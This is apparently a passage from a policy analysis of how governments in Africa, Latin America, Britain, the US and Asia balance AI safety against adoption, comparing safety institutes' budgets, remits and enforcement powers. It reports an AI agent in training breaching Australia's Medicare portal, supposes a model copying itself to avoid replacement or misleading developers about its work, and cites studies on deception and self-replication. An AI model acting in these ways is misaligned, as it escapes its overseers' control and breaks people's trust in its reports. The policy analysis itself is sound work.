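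The weakness of treating safety as a condition of adoption is that effort follows public worry. Suppose that a third of small firms avoid chatbots because the answers are often wrong, and that hardly any have thought about the risk that a future model might sabotage a power grid. A government that chose safety measures by how much they would increase adoption would spend everything on accuracy, even if the expected harm from sabotage were far greater, because preventing sabotage would persuade almost no firms to adopt AI.

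The argument also depends on the people at risk being the ones who decide whether to use the product. The Medicare portal's managers could not have protected it by refusing to buy ChatGPT, because OpenAI's agent came from outside, during research unrelated to Australian adoption. Advice to companies that use agents, like Singapore's, would not have helped much either.

A more far-sighted version of the argument avoids part of this problem. One disaster could turn the public against AI for years, so even a government that cared only about adoption should try to prevent it. The Singapore Consensus hints at this when it mentions avoiding a backlash. But this version of the argument still undervalues prevention, because it counts the lost sales and leaves out most of the harm. It also requires ministers to spend money now to protect trust that the public has not yet lost.

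Japan and Australia justify everyday safety as a condition of adoption, but they cite security for at least some of the gravest risks, as Britain and the United States do. Japan gave its institute the task of evaluating frontier models for reasons of national security, and Australia assigned the prospect of artificial general intelligence to its security agencies.

The Australian dates show how much it matters whether a breach is discovered. Charlton defended the reliance on existing regulators in July, about three weeks after the agent had entered the portal. The danger was the same then as in November, but the government did not know about the breach, so the breach had not lowered anyone's trust.

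## Safety where economic development comes first: Africa and Latin America

African countries mostly use AI built by foreign companies, and their governments often worry less about what it might do than about missing out on it. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan quote him in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, an essay on AI policy in Africa, and find that governments pay close attention to AI's economic promise and comparatively little to its safety. Their ratings mostly support this, but vary widely between countries and sometimes between documents from the same government.

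### Thirteen strategies and 35 statements

Iluobe and Selvan read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union that were public in mid-2026, along with 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They read every document in full and rated it by hand. They had considered using software to sort the texts by topic, but African governments have made few statements that are mainly about AI, and those differ too much in length, type and language. Rating by hand seems sensible for a region with little to count, since the Igarapé Institute found only 15 initiatives in sub-Saharan Africa.

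Iluobe and Selvan rated the strategies on four dimensions. Tone is "enthusiastic" if a document presents AI as an opportunity, "instrumental" if it presents AI as a development tool that needs managing, and "cautious" if it calls for restraint. Development emphasis measures how strongly the document promotes AI as a way to transform the economy and modernise public services. The safety rating covers safety in the wide sense. Framework depth measures how specific the document is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. For the speeches, they dropped framework depth and sorted governments into "development champions", "strategic balancers" and "governance advocates".

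All 14 strategies were rated high on development emphasis. The Nigerian government links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and the Rwandan government wants the country to become Africa's AI hub. Framework depth was rated "substantive" for every country except Mauritania. The countries barely differ on these two ratings, but their safety ratings range from low to high.

| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements | Posture in speeches |
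|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
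| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | No rating | No rating |
| Uganda | No rating | Low | Development champion |

A strategy's tone doesn't reliably indicate its safety content. Ghana's strategy is enthusiastic but has a medium-high safety rating, while those of Benin, Mauritania and Zambia are more measured and have low ratings. Nigeria's strategy, one of the two with a high rating, contains a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks.

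These ratings are the judgements of two people, Iluobe and Selvan, who do not list the 35 statements or report any test of whether another reader would rate the documents the same way. They left out some material because of language and translation problems. Their essay ends by urging African governments to take AI safety more seriously, and if they expected to find neglect, they may have been quicker to see it. That could affect the choice between "medium" and "medium-high", but it is less likely to explain the gap between Morocco and Senegal.

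### When a strategy and speeches disagree

Ethiopia's strategy rates medium-high on safety, the same as Kenya's, but its speeches rate low, the same as Uganda's. Nigeria falls from high in its strategy to medium in its speeches, and Ghana and Rwanda each rate one step lower in their speeches. South Africa rates higher in its speeches than in its strategy. The African Union and the other four countries with both ratings rate the same in strategies and speeches.

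Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often contain goals that a government can't meet in the near term. Officials can easily add a chapter on risk, whereas a prime minister addressing investors may prefer not to mention it. But speeches aren't necessarily a better guide to a government's priorities, because what leaders say depends on the occasion. The 35 statements come from 11 sources, or about three each, so remarks at one product launch could decide a country's rating. Strategies and speeches differ in five countries, four of them in the same direction, which is too little evidence to conclude that African leaders generally play safety down when they speak.

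A country's rating for speeches is easily confused with its rating for strategy. In one passage of their essay, Iluobe and Selvan group Ethiopia with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as countries that focus much more on adoption, which fits Ethiopia's speeches but not the rating they gave its strategy. Their tables avoid this problem by reporting both ratings.

### Near-term and structural risks

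Iluobe and Selvan divide AI safety concerns into "proximate" and "structural" risks. Proximate risks come from AI systems already in use, and include disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. A government can reduce them with domestic laws and by working with technology companies. Structural risks are longer-term and cross borders. They include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. One kind of risk can worsen the other, for example if disinformation weakens the institutions meant to restrain powerful companies.

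The structural category is broader than safety in the narrow sense. A strategy containing a warning about dependence on American cloud companies would count as structural even if it never mentioned loss of control. When Iluobe and Selvan match their categories to MIT's list of AI risks, the structural risks they identify are centralised power and governance failure rather than misaligned goals. Their finding therefore can't be converted into a share for safety in the narrow sense.

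When the African documents discuss safety, they overwhelmingly discuss proximate risks, especially disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan first report that structural risks receive little attention, then conclude that they seemingly receive none. Their own evidence contradicts the second claim. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which both look structural, and Iluobe and Selvan credit Morocco with going further than any other African country on the risks of advanced AI.

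They suggest that proximate risks get more attention than structural ones because they have identifiable victims and fit the work of existing regulators, and because politicians are often victims of deepfakes themselves. The MIT team suggested something similar about American documents. Ignorance of the structural risks is a less convincing explanation, at least for Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, whose governments signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm.

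### Whether safety is a luxury for poor countries

One view is that governments can afford to work on AI safety only after they have met more basic needs. A health ministry that is short of nurses has good reason not to hire people to test chatbots. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who went further and said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. His position would rule out most of the 13 strategies entirely, including their chapters on safety.

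Iluobe and Selvan accept that scarce resources explain part of the neglect, but they have two objections. The first is that many of the harms are already present. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that altered audio clips and social media bots helped to inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and that OpenAI has documented attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. Neither example is very strong evidence of harm from AI. The Kenyan election took place before the release of ChatGPT, and people can alter a recording or run bots without advanced AI. The Ghanaian example doesn't show that the attempts succeeded.

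Even with better examples, this objection would mostly support action on proximate risks, which many of these governments already discuss. The argument that safety is a luxury is more persuasive for structural risks, where the harm is less certain and a poor country acting alone can do little. For example, a testing laboratory in Addis Ababa would not change how a Californian company trains its models. Iluobe and Selvan reply that infrastructure, standards and governance arrangements are hard to reverse, so governments that wait will have fewer options. Their reply is convincing for dependence on foreign suppliers, but less so for misaligned systems, whose developers are in other countries.

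Their second objection is that the trade-off between safety and opportunity isn't fixed, partly because large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities. They cite research on the companies' power over policy but give no example of a company steering an African government away from safety.

Other safety measures cost less than building a laboratory. Safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African settings, partly because of the number of languages, according to research that Iluobe and Selvan cite. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Amharic, and a test written only in English would not detect this. Yet only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Sending a few experts to help write the tests would cost far less than duplicating the tests.

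Among the 13 countries, richer ones do not consistently have higher safety ratings. Ethiopia and Rwanda are among the poorest per person, but their strategies rate medium-high. Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire are richer but rate low, and South Africa, the richest, rates medium. This is limited evidence that safety is not simply a luxury, since there are only 13 ratings and the range of incomes is fairly narrow. Governments of rich countries also put growth first, as Canada's did in its strategy, so a heavy emphasis on development is not in itself a sign of poverty.

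### Brazil: duties for powerful models, defined by rights

Brazil and Chile are richer than any of the 13 African countries, and neither has passed a general AI law. Brazil's upper house approved a bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies the following March, according to the Senado Federal. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chamber's president put off a vote until there was agreement with the Senate. On 5 November, a committee was still waiting for an opinion from Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the bill, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). If the Chamber changes the bill, it will go back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so those provisions could not apply before December 2028.

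The Senate's version (National Congress of Brazil, 2024) resembles the EU's AI Act. It would ban several uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, predicting crimes from people's personality traits, and producing child sexual abuse material. However, the law would not apply to systems made and used solely for national defence, which weakens the ban on autonomous weapons. High-risk uses include hiring, university admissions, medical diagnosis and border control. People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, challenge the result and ask for a human review. Critics say South Korea's law lacks rights of this kind.

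Brazil's AI bill addresses advanced AI through duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Before releasing such a model commercially, a developer would have to document its tests, record any risks it could not remove and publish a summary of the training data. But the definition of systemic risk covers only significant effects on individual and social fundamental rights (quoted in Batista, 2025, *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*). The European definition also names public health, safety and security. Neither the Brazilian definition nor the list of duties before release mentions loss of control, misalignment or help with weapons. A lawyer could argue that an AI system beyond human control would threaten the right to life, but a developer reading the bill would probably think of discrimination first.

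The bill also exempts research and testing before release, except for tests under real conditions. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was still in training, but it was using the live internet, so a Brazilian court might have to decide whether the exemption applied.

Ribeiro has recently discussed risks that the Senate's text does not name. In August 2026, he emphasised Brazil's opportunity in the new digital economy, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 11 November, he said that leaders of large AI companies were worried about the "risco de perda de controle" (risk of loss of control), and that some companies had difficulty controlling their own systems, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). Someone who read only the bill would miss this concern,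 whereas in Ethiopia the speeches understate the concern in the written policy. Ribeiro could still add loss of control to the bill, but it would then have to return to the Senate.

### Chile: a change of president and a change of bill

Chile's bill has passed the lower house and is now in the Senate. On 26 October 2026, a Senate committee approved it in general, which means the committee supports having a law but has not settled the wording, as Gandolfi explains in *Ley de IA en Chile* (2026). The committee proposed 4 December as the deadline for amendments. The bill sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and includes bans and fines, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026).

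Chile's present government doesn't want the country's AI bill, which dates from Gabriel Boric's presidency and follows the European model. *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (T13, 2026) reports that Ximena Lincolao, the science minister under President José Antonio Kast, called the bill "incongruente" (inconsistent) and prefers the approach of the United States and Singapore, which she thinks encourages investment. Her planned replacement would drop the risk categories and the penalties specific to AI, and let companies test products under lighter rules (Corvalán, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, 2026). Singapore's government combines light rules with testing tools it built and safety research it funds, so copying only the rules would leave out much of its approach.

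In October, Lincolao said there was no need to choose between innovation and safety and urged people to leave fear out of the debate, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). Japan's government also says the two don't conflict, but it uses this to justify more testing. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports that Lincolao's draft AI law then met technical, legal and fiscal objections from within the government, partly over a generous tax break for technology companies.

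The Chilean debate is mostly about everyday harms. Gandolfi lists discrimination, misuse of personal data, and automated decisions that people cannot understand or challenge. *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), an opinion column in El Mostrador, gives the example of a chatbot that tells someone the wrong deadline for a subsidy. Chile's science ministry has signed a memorandum with OpenAI on training officials and using AI in public administration. Congress has voted to delay a data protection law until October 2027. The law would give people some protection against automated decisions.

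Some deputies have also raised more severe risks. In September, Patricio Briones called for rules to prevent possible dangers to humanity in the near future, according to Radio Polar's *Parlamentarios y expertos abogan por una regulación estratégica de la IA* (2026). Alejandro Riquelme wanted to regulate only military and security uses of AI, which he compared to atomic technology.

Chile also counts against the theory that countries emphasise AI safety more as they get richer. It is richer than Brazil, yet its government wants to remove the kind of risk categories that Brazil's Senate approved. Chile did not get poorer between Boric's bill and Lincolao's draft, so the change of government explains the new approach better than income does.

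## Checking stated emphasis against institutions, money and enforcement

A government's policy document can list far more work than the government funds. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended many tasks for the federal testing centre, now called CAISI, from evaluating frontier models to shaping international standards. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that doing all of them would cost at least $84 million a year. In 2026 the centre had about $15 million. The recommendations are also not legally binding, so anyone who coded only the plan's text would overstate what the government was doing.

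Policy documents can also understate a country's emphasis on safety. The British press release of February 2025 left out alignment and loss of control, but the institute it described still researches both.

Three checks help to test a country's stated emphasis on safety: whether a public body is responsible for dealing with the risk, whether it has enough money and staff to do that job, and what happens if a company refuses to cooperate. A minister can rewrite a mandate that rests on an announcement much more easily than one that rests on a law. A large sum may cover several years; for example, £120 million over four years is £30 million a year. A legal power may carry a penalty too small to deter companies, as in South Korea.

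### The institutes compared

The table applies these checks to seven bodies. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Body | Founded | Budget | Staff | Power over developers | Stated risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | 2023 | £66 million a year, before the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | None | Misuse for cyber attacks and weapons; alignment, control and autonomy; influence on people |
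| CAISSI (US) | 2023 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Less than a third of the British institute's | None | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons; hidden flaws in foreign models |
| AI Office (EU) | 2024 | – | – | Can inspect companies and demand information; the Commission can fine them | Weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | 2024 | – | – | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI law | Includes loss of control |
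| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | 2024 | – | Due to roughly double | None | Threats to national security from frontier models |
| AI Safety Institute (Canada) | 2024 | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million more promised in 2026 | – | None | Disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, systems that hinder human oversight |
| AI Safety Institute (Australia) | 2025 | – | – | None yet; proposed duties would make developers accept its assessments | Dangerous capabilities and the harms people suffer from them |

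The British budget and staff figures come from the AI Security Institute itself, and the staff comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Of the seven bodies, only the EU's AI Office is also a regulator.

The Associated Press put the British institute's budget at about eight times the American centre's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. Transformer's comparison counts a loan to the American centre from a government fund for modernising technology.

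### A centre with a mandate but little influence

CAISSI shows why a mandate alone is weak evidence of a government's emphasis on safety. In 2026 the US government blocked and later reopened access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested one of them days before the government took it offline, but Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre.

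Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent agency has been its acting director since. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics told Associated Press that this could let politics affect the centre's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

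The centre stopped publishing its assessments of models, but outsiders can still examine some of its methods. A NIST page lists a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using AI, which is open for comment until February 2027. The methods alone do not show which models failed.

In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill, proposed an amendment to provide $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment. The administration had separately asked for $27 million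 for 2027, close to IFP's estimate of $26 million for a minimal version of the centre.

### Loss of control in one remit and not the other

South Korea's institute includes loss of control in its scope. The American centre concentrates on weapons and cyber attacks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate also covers foreign models that might contain backdoors, and protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

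If a model under test copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced, investigating would be central to the Korean institute's job. The American centre could also investigate, but it would have to present the case as a cyber risk. A case in which a model only misled its developers about whether it had finished its work would be harder to fit into the American remit.

Whether the American focus is sensible depends on how much evidence a government should want before acting. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-replication, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They judged each study by whether it measured the right thing, covered enough of it and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated loss of control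 as "weakly plausible" overall, and no study did well on the last criterion. An official who wanted to focus on demonstrable risks could cite these findings.

But "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. Uuk and colleagues also point out that researchers can't responsibly create realistic conditions for the most dangerous behaviour, so the evidence for this risk may always look weaker than the evidence for simpler ones. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Uuk and colleagues advise safety institutes to take loss of control seriously without diverting resources from risks with better evidence. Some tests cover both kinds of risk, since a model that can copy itself would also be useful to a criminal.

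The two institutes probably differ less in expertise than their remits suggest. In July 2026 the American centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and the centre has since published practices for handling incidents during training. South Korea's wider remit doesn't show how much time its institute spends on loss of control.

### Britain tests models by permission

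The British institute is well funded and well staffed, with a broad remit, but it cannot make a company hand over a model. By March 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to its parent department (DSIT, 2026). This work depends on the developers' consent and, in practice, on the American government's consent too.

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld in September, was the first of the company's models that the institute could not evaluate before release. A senior American official justified the White House's request to keep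 other new models from British testers by saying "they're American companies".

The interruption was short and incomplete. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and that access returned after 17 days. Still, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

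Voluntary access has advantages. In May, The Indian Express described how the institute's testers got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and gave the company the results so it could fix the problem. A developer might be less open with testers who could also fine it.

A committee of MPs has proposed a way to avoid this problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a legal power to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training, delay a release or suspend a service. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks are acceptable. Companies might still withhold information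 if they knew it would reach the regulator, but at least the testers would not impose the penalties.

The government took a step in the same direction in October, when it proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). This power would be hard to use against a company whose models and staff are in California, particularly if the American government objected.

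In the meantime, ministers mostly rely on requests to companies. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that at the start of October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that humans must keep control of AI, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The budget a month earlier had made a firmer commitment of £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

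### The network and its new name

The institutes cooperate through a network that began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members describe themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them (Government of Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

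Most of the cooperation is about methods. Two institutes that ask the same model the same questions can get different results if one gives the model more time or better tools, so they need to agree on procedures before comparing findings. The members meet to compare techniques and publish shared practices, most recently in Seoul in 2026. Several institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Some pairs also work together directly, as Singapore and Japan did on language models. The network cannot require members to test anything or developers to cooperate.

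In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name describes the network's work fairly, since that work was already largely about measurement.

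The network's new name also leaves out the purpose of the measuring. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports the omission. The British and American members had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, and a neutral title may have made it easier for the Americans to stay, although the official explanation does not mention this. The network's stated reasons have also moved towards adoption. The British AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that shared ways of understanding AI are needed "to build trust and support confident adoption". The same test results can serve either safety or adoption, so the new name is poor evidence that members have stopped looking for dangerous behaviour.

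### How few provisions have enforcement behind them

Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments against 29 risks, looking for enforcement in the texts themselves. A text scores 0 on a risk it does not mention, 1 if it only acknowledges the risk, 2 if it gives specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back them up. The mean score was only 0.64.

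Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories, which gives 168 combinations of instrument and category.

| Score | Meaning | Share of the 168 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 58% |
| 1 | Mentioned only | 30% |
| 2 | Specific provisions | 10% |
| 3 | Provisions with enforcement | 2% |

The 2% is three or four cells, almost all from the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

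Alignment and control scored highest of the eight categories, with an average of 1.04, and economic risks scored lowest, with 0.30. In the American federal documents, misaligned goals came joint 17th of 24 risks. Franklin's selection may explain the difference, because it consisted of prominent instruments relevant to frontier AI and included companies' own policies. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act.

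The scores are one author's judgements, though Franklin published the passages behind them so others could challenge them. The mean also penalises specialised laws. A law with full enforcement against three of the 29 risks and nothing on the rest would average 0.31, while a declaration that mentioned 20 risks in passing would average 0.69. The scoring also predates August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of the most capable models. The scarcity of enforcement is a more reliable finding than the mean, because a few disputed scores would not change it much.

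### Whether the words matter

Some critics conclude that ethical language is a substitute for action. A government that endorses trustworthy AI gets credit at home and at summits, and the endorsement requires almost nothing of it. Franklin's scores are consistent with this criticism, since 88% of the cells record either no mention or a mention without provisions. So are the lack of evaluations in the OECD record and a list of federal tasks that have less than a fifth of the money they need.

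These facts show that governments have taken little action, but they don't show that statements replaced it. That would be true only if a government would have done more had it been unable to make the statement. Australia may be the nearest example. Its 2025 plan promised to keep people safe while shelving mandatory guardrails, and the promise may have made the guardrails easier to drop. But business had opposed them, and the government might well have dropped them anyway.

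Stated aims can still shape later laws and budgets. Officials who want money for testing, for example, can point to a commitment their minister has already made. There is some good evidence of this influence. Leaders at the Seoul summit backed a network of safety institutes in May 2024, and the network existed six months later. The preamble of the EU's AI Act repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control and human intent, and the EU's code of practice then covered loss of control.

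In January 2025 the British government promised the institute continued support and a basis in law. It acted on the first promise five months later, when its spending review set aside £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million (12%) for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. But in November 2026 the MPs reported that the institute still worked without a legislative framework.

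Relying on examples like Seoul and Bletchley also introduces bias. Anyone who starts from an existing law and looks backwards will nearly always find an earlier speech or declaration on the same subject, but will miss the promises that led nowhere. A fairer test would take every safety commitment that a set of governments made in, say, 2023, and check three years later how many had led to a budget line, a working body or a binding duty. Even a high rate would not prove that the commitments caused the action, because governments that already intend to act are more likely to promise it.

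### How the United States moves down the table

The United States has far more AI initiatives than Britain or Canada in the Igarapé Institute's count, but the three countries rank in a different order by spending on their testing bodies.

Britain's £66 million a year is about $88 million, or roughly $1.27 per person for a population of 69 million. The American centre's $15 million comes to about 4 cents per person for a population of 340 million. Canada's first C$50 million works out to C$10 million a year, or about 17 US cents per person for a population of 41 million.

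| | Recorded AI initiatives, to 2024 | Yearly budget of testing body, per person | Binding duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 131 | $0.04 | None federal; California since January 2026, New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | $1.27 | None |
| Canada | 16 at most | $0.17 | None |

The United States spends the least per person of the three, but this measure overstates the gap in one respect, because the same set of tests can serve a country of any size. By total budget, the American centre is ahead of Canada's but far behind Britain's. IFP compared the American and British budgets as shares of government spending, and found that the American centre would need $850 million a year to match Britain's share.

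Ranking by legal power changes the order again. Britain falls behind the United States, because California can already enforce duties on frontier developers, and the European Union ranks above both.

The budgets cover only one body in each country. American defence, energy and intelligence agencies also evaluate AI, sometimes in secret, so total federal spending on safety is certainly more than 4 cents a person. That total would have to be about 30 times the centre's budget to match what Britain spends per person on its institute alone.
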